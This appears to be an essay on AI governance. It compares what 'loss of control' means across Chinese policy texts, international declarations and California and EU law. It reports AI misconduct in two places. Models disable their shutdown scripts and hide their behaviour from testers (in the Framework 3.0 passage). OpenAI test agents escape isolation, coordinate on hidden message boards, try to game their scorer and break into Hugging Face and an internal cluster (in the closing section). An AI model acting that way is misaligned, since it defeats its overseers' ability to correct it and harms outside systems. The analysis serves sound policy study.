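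"Incidents where AI loses control" is a particularly bad translation because it makes the AI the one that loses control, when the drafters must have meant that AI goes out of control or that people lose control of it. Anyone comparing Chinese and English policy by searching translations for "loss of control" would miss some uses of *shikong*, and adding "loss of human control" to the search would bring in a passage whose Chinese original doesn't use *shikong*.

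The remedies are much more familiar. An appendix to Framework 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer quote, calls for a human control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". Sheehan and Singer also mention circuit breakers and "one-click control" for emergencies. Final authority lets a person overrule a decision, such as a large payment, while the system keeps running, whereas an emergency stop is for a system that people can no longer correct in the ordinary way.

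Chinese regulators have since applied the first idea to AI agents. In May 2026, according to The Straits Times, the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued guidelines that call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions and for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, which makes it sound more like an engineering fault than a struggle for power.

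Framework 3.0, which TC260 published in September 2026, describes some of this behaviour as already reported. One model kept running by altering or disabling the script that would have shut it down. Another detected that it was being tested and hid what it had done. In other cases, models broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface also warns that AI is starting to improve itself recursively, possibly faster than people can foresee or manage, the process Burnham warned about in London.

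### The meanings of "controllable"

A related word, *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), has a longer and more political history. In AI policy it often refers to safety. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI that is safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, according to *人工智能风险治理报告* ("AI risk governance report") by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2024). TC260 also uses the word this way when it warns that disobedient models threaten "controllability" and "interruptibility", meaning people's ability to direct a system and to stop it.

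In technology policy more generally, *kekong* ("controllable") often concerns who makes and supplies the equipment. China's National Security Law of 2015 calls for core network technology, critical infrastructure and important data to be *anquan kekong* (安全可控), "secure and controllable". When banking rules used similar language that year, American business groups complained that it would shut out foreign suppliers. A related phrase, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), is more explicit, since *zizhu* means "independent" or "self-reliant". At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for AI hardware and software that was *zizhu kekong*, referring to dependence on foreign chips and software. In the same speech, he called for AI that was safe, reliable and *kekong*, referring to the risks of AI itself.

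These two kinds of controllability can conflict. A Chinese bank could use American chips to run a model with a working off switch, but the US government may be able to stop it from buying more chips. Moving to Chinese chips and a Chinese model would solve the supply problem, but if the new model's off switch didn't work, the bank would have a worse problem.

The wording alone may not show whether a text is about the safety of AI or the security of technology supplies. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement of Framework 3.0 by the state news agency Xinhua, gives *anquan kekong* as part of the framework's guiding principle. The 2015 law uses the same four characters. In the framework they mainly concern the safety of AI, although it also lists foreign export controls as a threat to the supply of chips and software.

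*Kekong* can also describe what a model writes. In Framework 2.0, as CISS quotes it, safety guardrails filter a model's inputs and outputs to ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content". Some of this filtering, such as blocking leaks of personal data, would be normal anywhere. In China, compliance also means obeying political censorship. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the 2024 safety standard for generative AI, which lists inciting people to overthrow the socialist system among the main risks of AI-generated content. Providers have to suspend a user who asks for illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day.

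Officials and scholars also apply *kekong* ("controllable") to a risk that stays within acceptable limits. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, uses it roughly this way in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance", 2025), which compares a possible AI accident to Chernobyl. The best clue to the word's meaning is usually the noun that goes with it, because the meaning changes depending on whether the text describes a chip, an answer, an agent or a risk.

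### Human control or party control?

When a Chinese text calls for "human control", a Western reader may wonder which humans it refers to. Sheehan and Singer list among the party's fears the risk that AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's". They do not develop the idea, but there is a good deal of evidence that political control matters greatly in Chinese AI regulation.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined standards that Chinese authorities released in March 2025. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. The tests cover 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. A set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed an AI safety pledge in December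 2024 contributed to the standards. Colville concludes that the convergence some Western observers see between Chinese and international views of safety is partly imagined.

This is strong evidence about *anquan*, the word for both "safety" and "security", but weaker evidence about *shikong*. A chatbot that criticises the party would violate the standards, but officials would not necessarily describe it as AI that had escaped human control. Framework 2.0 lists content risks separately from the risk of AI breaking away from human control.

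The other reading is that Chinese and Western experts fear the same runaway systems. Wasil and Durgin collected public statements from both groups. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would by default end in catastrophe. Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity specialist, warned of autonomous systems that harm people to protect their own survival. The 2024 standard that punishes users for repeated political questions also tells providers to be careful with models that could deceive people or copy or modify themselves. Its drafters evidently worried about both dissent and runaway AI, and distinguished between them.

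However, Wasil and Durgin looked for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that such views exist but not how common they are. Experts who meet foreign colleagues are also a selected group. Xiao and colleagues give useful first-hand testimony that many on both sides "share similar concerns", but Xiao helps run the dialogue and argues for more of it. Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua sat with Bengio and Russell on the planning committee of *The Singapore Consensus*, but this too is better evidence of those scientists' views than of Chinese officials' views.

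More persuasive evidence comes from texts that Chinese bodies wrote mainly for a domestic audience. Sheehan and Singer think Framework 2.0 was one such text. It came out during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than a week later at the United Nations General Assembly, which would have offered a foreign audience. If they are right, its warning about runaway AI was more than a diplomatic gesture.

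The two readings are usually compatible. An AI system that nobody can stop is also outside the party's control, so even officials who cared only about the party's power would want an off switch. The readings differ when a system obeys its user but not the state. For example, a student in Chengdu might download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and get it to answer questions about democracy in Taiwan. The censors would have no control over the model even though the student had full control of it.

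Official usage leaves some room for calling this *shikong*. Framework 2.0 applies the word to an obedient model that tells a terrorist about weapons, a case in which the state loses control. But any government would want to prevent that, so this use does not show that the word covers political speech. The agent guidelines of May 2026 are evidence against the broader reading, because they give users the final say. Li's phrase "human-intended objectives" does not specify whose intentions count, but the American entry is just as vague about which "humans" must be able to direct a system.

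On this evidence, the party's interest partly explains why Beijing cares about runaway AI, but it does not give *shikong* a secret meaning. That suspicion is more justified with *kekong*, which openly covers political censorship and home-produced technology as well as safety. Chinese and American officials may also differ in how worried they are. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely consider AI powerful but governable, while the American debate focuses on whether it could threaten humanity. The two sides can disagree about how likely loss of control is and still mean the same thing by the phrase.

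### A comparison of 44 documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and a few other bodies, read them in the original languages, and sorted 430 passages by the risks and policies they discussed. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own people. They then rated the agreement on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

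Agreement was strong on unreliable systems and on telling users too little about how a system works. It was moderate on "dangerous capabilities", a category that combines weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and AI autonomy. Within that category, the team found "some evidence" of Chinese concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human control, but the American documents discussed these dangers far more.

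This supports a weak form of the shared-worry reading, because the concern was present in China but less common. Colville's view has some support too, because the team found that Chinese tests of AI models concentrated more on politically sensitive content. One state-linked test grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography, so its testers treated an explanation of a dangerous synthesis as illegal content.

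Siddiqui and colleagues compared ideas rather than words, so their results cannot show whether *shikong* and "loss of control" mean the same thing. They also did not rate AI autonomy separately from the other dangerous capabilities. Two researchers classified each case of overlap and discussed their disagreements, but the team did not calculate how consistently different people coded the passages.

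The sample is also out of date. The team collected its documents in April 2024, five months before the first Chinese framework introduced an explicit scenario of runaway AI. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and the analysis relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. A new comparison would add three Chinese frameworks and drop the most important American document, so the gap might well be much smaller, or even reversed in the official texts.

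## How did rival governments and companies come to sign the same words?

Rival governments are most likely to use the same words about AI in international declarations, which Siddiqui and colleagues left out of their comparison. Governments and companies may be able to sign the same words because "control" is vague enough for each to read its own fear into it. Whether that explanation is right depends partly on who agreed to which words.

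Five texts matter most. Governments adopted three of them at AI summits at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in New Delhi. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the fourth, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the fifth, the Paris Declaration.

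| Text | Words on control | Senses they allow | Who agreed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Behaviour, and perhaps human influence over society | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China and Britain | Companies, since only governments took part in the declaration |
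| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | A "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | Behaviour, and custody if a model copies itself | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States and Britain | China |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI | None in particular | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None of the main AI powers |
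| Call for Control, September 2026 | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | Behaviour, human influence over society, and government control of companies | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control" | Behaviour | Nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | The United States, China, Google, Meta |

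The Bletchley and New Delhi texts are the only two of these that both the United States and China agreed to. The New Delhi phrase does not specify who might lose control, so Bletchley is the main case of rival states accepting the same words about control.

Counts of the 2026 signatories differ, partly because both texts stayed open to new signatures. On 21 September the Call had 22 signatories, including two from Finland and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the total as 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, so either another country had joined or she had counted Finland twice.

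The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The list that the Government of the Netherlands published the next day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out Sakana AI. For Paris, the table counts every government and company on either list.

### The Bletchley sentence

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, gives two sources of substantial risk from the most capable models: "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

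A terrorist who gets help from a model that follows his instructions falls under misuse, so the words about control hardly cover proliferation. Theft doesn't fit them well either, since a thief acts on purpose and the stolen copy may do exactly what he wants. An accidental leak is unintended, but it has nothing to do with how the model behaves. The words most naturally describe people losing control over a system's behaviour because the system is misaligned.

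The sentence does not specify whose intent counts, though. Suppose a bank's trading agent makes large profits by a method that ruins small savers. The bank intended this, the savers did not, and a regulator would have forbidden it if asked. All of them are human, so the sentence could refer to the intent of any of them. A government that thinks the state should decide what AI is for could therefore accept the same sentence as a government that would leave the decision to a company's engineers.

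"Issues" is also a weaker word than "loss", since an issue of control can be as minor as a car pulling slightly to the left. Further down, the declaration encourages developers to be open about their plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control", this time without mentioning intent. Most readers would assume that the phrase means the same as before, though on its own it could cover people who hand decisions to obedient systems until they can't take them back.

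The drafters also openly allowed for disagreement. Countries may classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a government that wanted its own definition of a control problem did not need vague wording to get one.

### What three governments feared in October 2023

Britain, the United States and China each set out their worries about AI in the month before the Bletchley summit. Britain's discussion paper warned of AI systems that seek influence and of people who hand over too many decisions to AI. President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit, singled out models that could help someone make weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". China's Global AI Governance Initiative asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and separately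 called for cooperation against terrorists and criminals who misuse it.

All three governments therefore had some version of the fear in the Bletchley sentence, even allowing for the wider meanings of "control" in Chinese. They also all feared misuse. The Bletchley sentence left out Britain's worry about people handing over decisions to AI, which neither of the other two documents described as a loss of control.

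In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) thought that the range of signatories, from Kenya to the United States and China, showed far more room for agreement than people often perceive. He added that key aspects of alignment were still under-defined, and that the test would be cooperation on concrete steps. In an online discussion, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, one reader rated the wording "maybe B+" and pointed out that it did not mention an AI takeover. Governments can agree that people should be able to direct AI and still disagree about how badly things could go if they can't.

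### Clearer words in Seoul, vaguer ones in New Delhi

Six months later in Seoul, ministers described the danger much more precisely. They wrote of models that might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. The United States and Britain signed the statement. China attended the summit but did not sign.

China probably didn't stay out of the Seoul statement because it described the danger too clearly. The first Chinese AI Safety Governance Framework came out only four months later, and its scenario of runaway AI is at least as blunt as anything in the Seoul statement. China's government may have objected to another part of the statement, or to the group of countries behind it.

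Sixteen companies signed a separate set of promises in Seoul, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could draw up its own list of risks, so they did not have to agree on what a loss of control was.

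Anthropic already had a list of risks in its safety policy of September 2023. One category, "containment risks", had two examples: a model that someone steals and uses to make weapons, and a model that escapes on its own while the company is using it internally. The category therefore covered both loss of custody and loss of control over behaviour. Google DeepMind and Meta later categorised the risks differently, but none of these approaches broke the promise that all three companies had made.

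The United States and China again signed the same text in the New Delhi declaration. Almost any government could endorse "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, whether it fears runaway agents or only faulty software or unreliable foreign suppliers.

### Why Britain signed in Paris but not in September

The Call for Control has the broadest wording of the five texts. Its examples are AI systems that got round testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems, so it was clearly written with AI behaviour in mind. But its main sentence is about "AI" in general, and would also apply to a country whose ministries could no longer override their software. The Finnish announcement describes the aim as keeping the most advanced models under *ihmiskunnan* ("humanity's") control.

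The Call's title can also refer to something governments do to companies, as in "arms control". That reading fits the Call's last request, that UN members explore a new institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, had compared AI to weapons a few days earlier. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he said that if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of what they produced, "we" would have stepped in, meaning the government would have taken some control.

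Britain, France and Japan had not signed by 22 September, when *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported pressure on the British government to do so. All three later signed in Paris.

They can hardly have stayed out of the Call because they disliked human control, since the Paris Declaration deals with loss of control more explicitly than the Call does. The Declaration separates "dangerous misuse", including cyberattacks and weapons, from the risks of autonomy and misalignment, and places loss of control with the latter, so its wording does not easily cover a terrorist or a thief. It is less precise about reporting. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information on "AI control incidents" and of aligning how they classify incidents, which presumably still differs among them.

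The texts differ more in the duties they set out than in the dangers they describe. The Call asks for mandatory testing before release. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments did not have to consider a new institution. The signatories did commit to comply strictly with safety standards, but only those that national authorities set or recognise.

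This comparison suggests that Britain cared more about what it would have to do than about the meaning of "control". Other explanations are possible, because France and Burnham were each planning their own initiatives. Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Britain may have preferred not to join one group of countries before taking on that role.

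### What Britain and the companies wanted from Paris

The Paris text matches Burnham's fears fairly well. Three weeks after the signing, he proposed a principle of human control that is very close to what China had asked of developers in 2023. He was worried about how AI systems behave, and the AI Security Institute gave him reason to be. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. The suspected use of AI in the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions counts as misuse, which the Paris text also covers.

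Burnham's government was less united than his statement suggests. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address. Its next agreement, signed with Norway on 12 November, was less specific than the Paris text both countries had signed that week. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) plans exchanges on testing and evaluation and refers to "safety and security risks", but does not mention control.

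The promise to be able to shut down models covers only operations "within their control", so OpenAI and Microsoft could sign in Paris without contradicting the open letter on open weights. Hugging Face and Mistral AI, whose businesses depend heavily on open models, could sign for the same reason. The clause that mentions both the removal of safeguards and the benefits of open weights looks like a compromise between people who disagreed, though that is a guess from the wording.

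OpenAI also had its own reasons to worry about behaviour. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous capabilities, has three main categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI included the last partly because self-improvement could make AI harder to control. All three categories fit within the Paris Declaration.

The term "loss of control" doesn't cover one of Anthropic's fears, which is that Beijing will control the most powerful AI. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in September that regulating the most advanced AI would require cooperation between the United States and China. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), he also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. Anthropic could sign a text about loss of control in good conscience, but it would have had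 trouble getting China to sign one that also covered the risk of Chinese dominance.

### "Super Intelligence" in Washington, "AI" in Beijing

In late September Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced talks on AI and a channel for incidents, but described them in different words. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the channel one for "SI incidents". China's State Council, in its English text, called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

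President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, because he dislikes the word "artificial". In its usual sense, the term would limit the channel to machines that may not exist yet, making it useless for today's agents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to adopt Trump's term. But neither the State Council's text nor Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses it, so the governments did not visibly agree even on what to call the subject.

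The difference between "SI" and "AI" is probably harmless, since both seem to refer to the same technology. The unclear meaning of "incident" is a bigger problem. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

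The two sides had named different dangers before the announcement. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was concerned about non-state actors. China's announcement that month gave no details, but *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes several Chinese scholars who wanted a wider agenda. Sun Chenghao listed loss of control over AI agents alongside terrorist misuse and deepfakes. Xiao Qian, who worries about malfunctions that look like attacks, wanted a way to communicate about incidents.

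In September, Trump called fears of existential risk from AI a "sick conspiracy" and told the UN he would resist attempts to restrain the technology. During the visit, Xi spoke of guarding together against "misuse or malicious use", and *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) adds that he wanted AI to develop under human control. TC260's Framework 3.0, from the same month, describes models that disabled shutdown scripts. The two leaderships therefore agreed most clearly on the risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists, while China also worried about how the systems themselves behaved.

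How governments would use a telephone line depends on which reading they have in mind. If an American company's agent went beyond its instructions and broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, the Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from the United States. A call could prevent a crisis in this case, which is the one that worries Xiao. It is plausible, because in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If a criminal group got hold of a powerful model, as Bessent fears, the call would be a warning about someone else. If hackers in China stole an American company's weights, Washington would probably prefer sanctions to a call.

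The word can stay vague as long as the parties only have to answer each other. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, they agreed to use it in an "emergency" without defining the term. In 1971 they also promised to notify each other of particular events, such as an unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. That kind of promise needs a definition, because otherwise neither side can tell whether the other has broken it. The AI channel is still at the stage of the 1963 agreement.

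A duty to report would also be harder to agree on. An engineer who tells a rival how an agent escaped may reveal weaknesses in the company's security. Both governments would therefore have a reason to keep the definition narrow, even if they feared the same events.

### Three explanations for the shared wording

Constructive ambiguity is the deliberate use of wording that each party can read in its own way. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledges" the view of Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait that there is one China, without stating whether it agrees. Both sides knew they disagreed, and they chose a verb that didn't require either to give up its position. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the text, later described the formula as ambiguous in his memoirs and was evidently pleased with it.

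The same could be true of AI declarations. But governments might also use the same words because they fear the same thing, or because the promises are so weak that nobody bothers to argue about what the words mean. Different evidence would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Drafts | Negotiators' accounts | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive ambiguity | A clear phrase gives way to a vague one | They knew they disagreed and chose the phrase for that reason | Signatories quarrel when an incident or a definition forces a choice |
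| Real overlap of fears | Clear wording on the danger survives | Each side raised the danger itself | Joint work on that danger |
| Promises too weak to dispute | Edits concentrate on duties | Nobody spent much time on the phrase | Little changes, and nobody complains |

The claim that Bletchley's drafters chose "issues of control" to hide a disagreement is an inference, because no account like Kissinger's seems to have appeared for that meeting. The declaration leaves "human intent" unspecified, which is some evidence for the claim. But in the documents of October 2023, before they met, the three governments had each named AI that escapes human control as a danger, which is evidence against it. Some vague phrases also have no diplomatic purpose and come from drafters who were in a hurry or had not made up their minds. Breese's report suggests that this can happen within a single government.

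The only public evidence of how the Paris text was drafted is a one-word difference between published versions. Canada's version calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". Canada apparently posted its version about an hour before the French presidency did, so someone may have added the word late, or Canada may have left it out by mistake. The clause on loss of control is identical in the Canadian and Dutch versions, so any late bargaining was probably about checking compliance.

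There is more evidence of real overlap than sceptics might expect. The United States and China held a dialogue in May 2024 and agreed later that year on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. That agreement specifies what people must control, so rivals can sometimes agree about AI without relying on a vague phrase. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's test was cooperation on concrete steps, and the two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. This does not prove that their fears differed, since two countries can both fear runaway AI and still refuse to work together because they fear each other more.

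The promises are weak. At Bletchley, governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The British-Norwegian statement creates no rights or obligations. The Paris Declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

Yet weak promises cannot be the whole explanation, because governments and companies sometimes refuse to sign weak texts. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the non-binding statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which China signed. Bessent took part in Macron's meeting in November 2026, but the United States did not sign the declaration. Google and Meta, which had signed in Seoul, did not sign it either. Signing evidently has consequences even if it creates no legal duty. For the Trump administration,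 signing the November declaration would have meant endorsing a warning about loss of control weeks after the president had dismissed such fears.

The best explanation differs between the texts. At Bletchley, the signatories' views overlapped to a limited extent and the text placed only light duties on them, which is enough to explain the wording. In Paris, the signatories had little need for an ambiguous phrase, since the governments most likely to disagree had not signed and the companies protected themselves with qualifications such as "within their control". The signatories may well have agreed on an off switch for different reasons, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. The American and Chinese use of "incidents" is the best candidate for constructive ambiguity, because the two governments had publicly stressed different dangers and then left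 the word undefined, though nobody has shown that they did so on purpose.

Burnham's plan for the G20 in 2027 could produce better evidence. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, so its negotiators will have to find words that both governments can accept. If an early draft specifies who must be able to stop an AI system and the final text does not, it will be important to know who asked for the change and whether they objected to the definition or to the duty that came with it.

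## Which events count once a law or a regulator uses the phrase?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. California's attorney general has since called this a loss of control and sued. Yet OpenAI apparently had no duty to report the break-in under SB 53, the California law that requires developers to report certain losses of control. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state office that receives the reports, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

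The two positions are compatible because SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody seems to have been hurt.

### Four kinds of incident in SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. These developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

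1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or "exfiltration" (removal), "that results in death or bodily injury"
2. harm that occurs because a "catastrophic risk" has become reality
3. "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
4. the use, by a model, of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

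SB 53 lists stolen weights separately from loss of control, as did SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft of weights or a model's failure to follow instructions if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers its weights have been stolen doesn't have to report the theft to the state until someone is hurt as a result.

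SB 53 does not define "loss of control". Its closest provision defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading "the control of its frontier developer or user". A court could use those last words to interpret "loss of control", or decide that the legislature used different words because it meant different things.

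The injury condition gives some odd results. If a frontier model running a warehouse robot ignores the stop command and bruises a worker's arm, that probably counts as a loss of control, because "bodily injury" has no minimum severity. If the same model locks a hospital's staff out of their records for a day but no patient is injured, that does not count.

The condition also weakens the deadlines. A developer must normally report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But a loss of control becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has been injured or killed, so the 24-hour rule can only help prevent further deaths or injuries. Deception, the fourth item, is the only one that can require a report before anyone suffers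 harm.

### Duties before anything goes wrong

SB 53 is broader in its rules on assessing risks. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", even if nobody has been injured.

Because a large developer must comply with its own framework, its promises about loss of control can become legally binding. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, which events count depends on what OpenAI meant by "loss of control" when it made the promise,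 because the legislature never defined the phrase.

The EU's Code of Practice treats loss of control mainly as a risk to assess. The Code covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and signatories must always consider loss of control for them. They must decide whether the risk is acceptable, reduce it if necessary, and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. When something goes wrong, the reporting deadline depends on the kind of harm, not on whether anyone calls it a loss of control.

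| | SB 53 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk |
| Before release | Large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | Signatories assess loss of control and report to the AI Office |
| During internal use | Large developers send the state a summary of their risk assessments, normally every three months | Signatories keep assessing a covered model throughout its life |
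| After an incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | First report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| If someone steals the weights | Report only if death or injury results | Report within 5 days as a serious cybersecurity breach |

The five-day reporting deadline applies whether a thief takes a model's weights or the model copies them out itself.

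### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had fewer safeguards than the company's public products. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they bypassed both restrictions.

One warning came in late May, when an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool led on-call staff to an improvised message board, but they decided the test could continue. In early July the agents caused an outage, and repairs to the affected service happened to erase the board, but the agents had built another by 8 July.

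METR, which evaluates AI models, describes the days that followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had used the main board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They could already work out the expected answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so breaking into another company did not improve the agents' scores.

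They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and disclosed it on 16 July. Meanwhile, from 13 to 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to begin stopping the runs. The next day, OpenAI linked the activity to the intrusion at Hugging Face, and it disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

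METR's findings are fairly strong evidence of what the agents did. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could redact the report, and METR had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that it describes as "often-unreliable". The attack on OpenAI's own network was outside the investigation's scope, so outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI for information about it.

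### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to "loss-of-control incidents" and says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The second statement is a paraphrase, so it does not show whether OpenAI used the words "lost control". The number is also hard to interpret without a rule for counting incidents, since an agent that opened one forbidden web page and 700 agents that attacked a company might each be one incident.

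Bonta uses the phrase to blame the developer. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. On this account, OpenAI lost control through its own carelessness, whatever the models' motives.

The two sides also disagree about when and how OpenAI found out. The complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack, whereas OpenAI says it found out through its own monitoring. A developer that learns from its victim that its agents have escaped has lost the ability to monitor them as well as to direct them.

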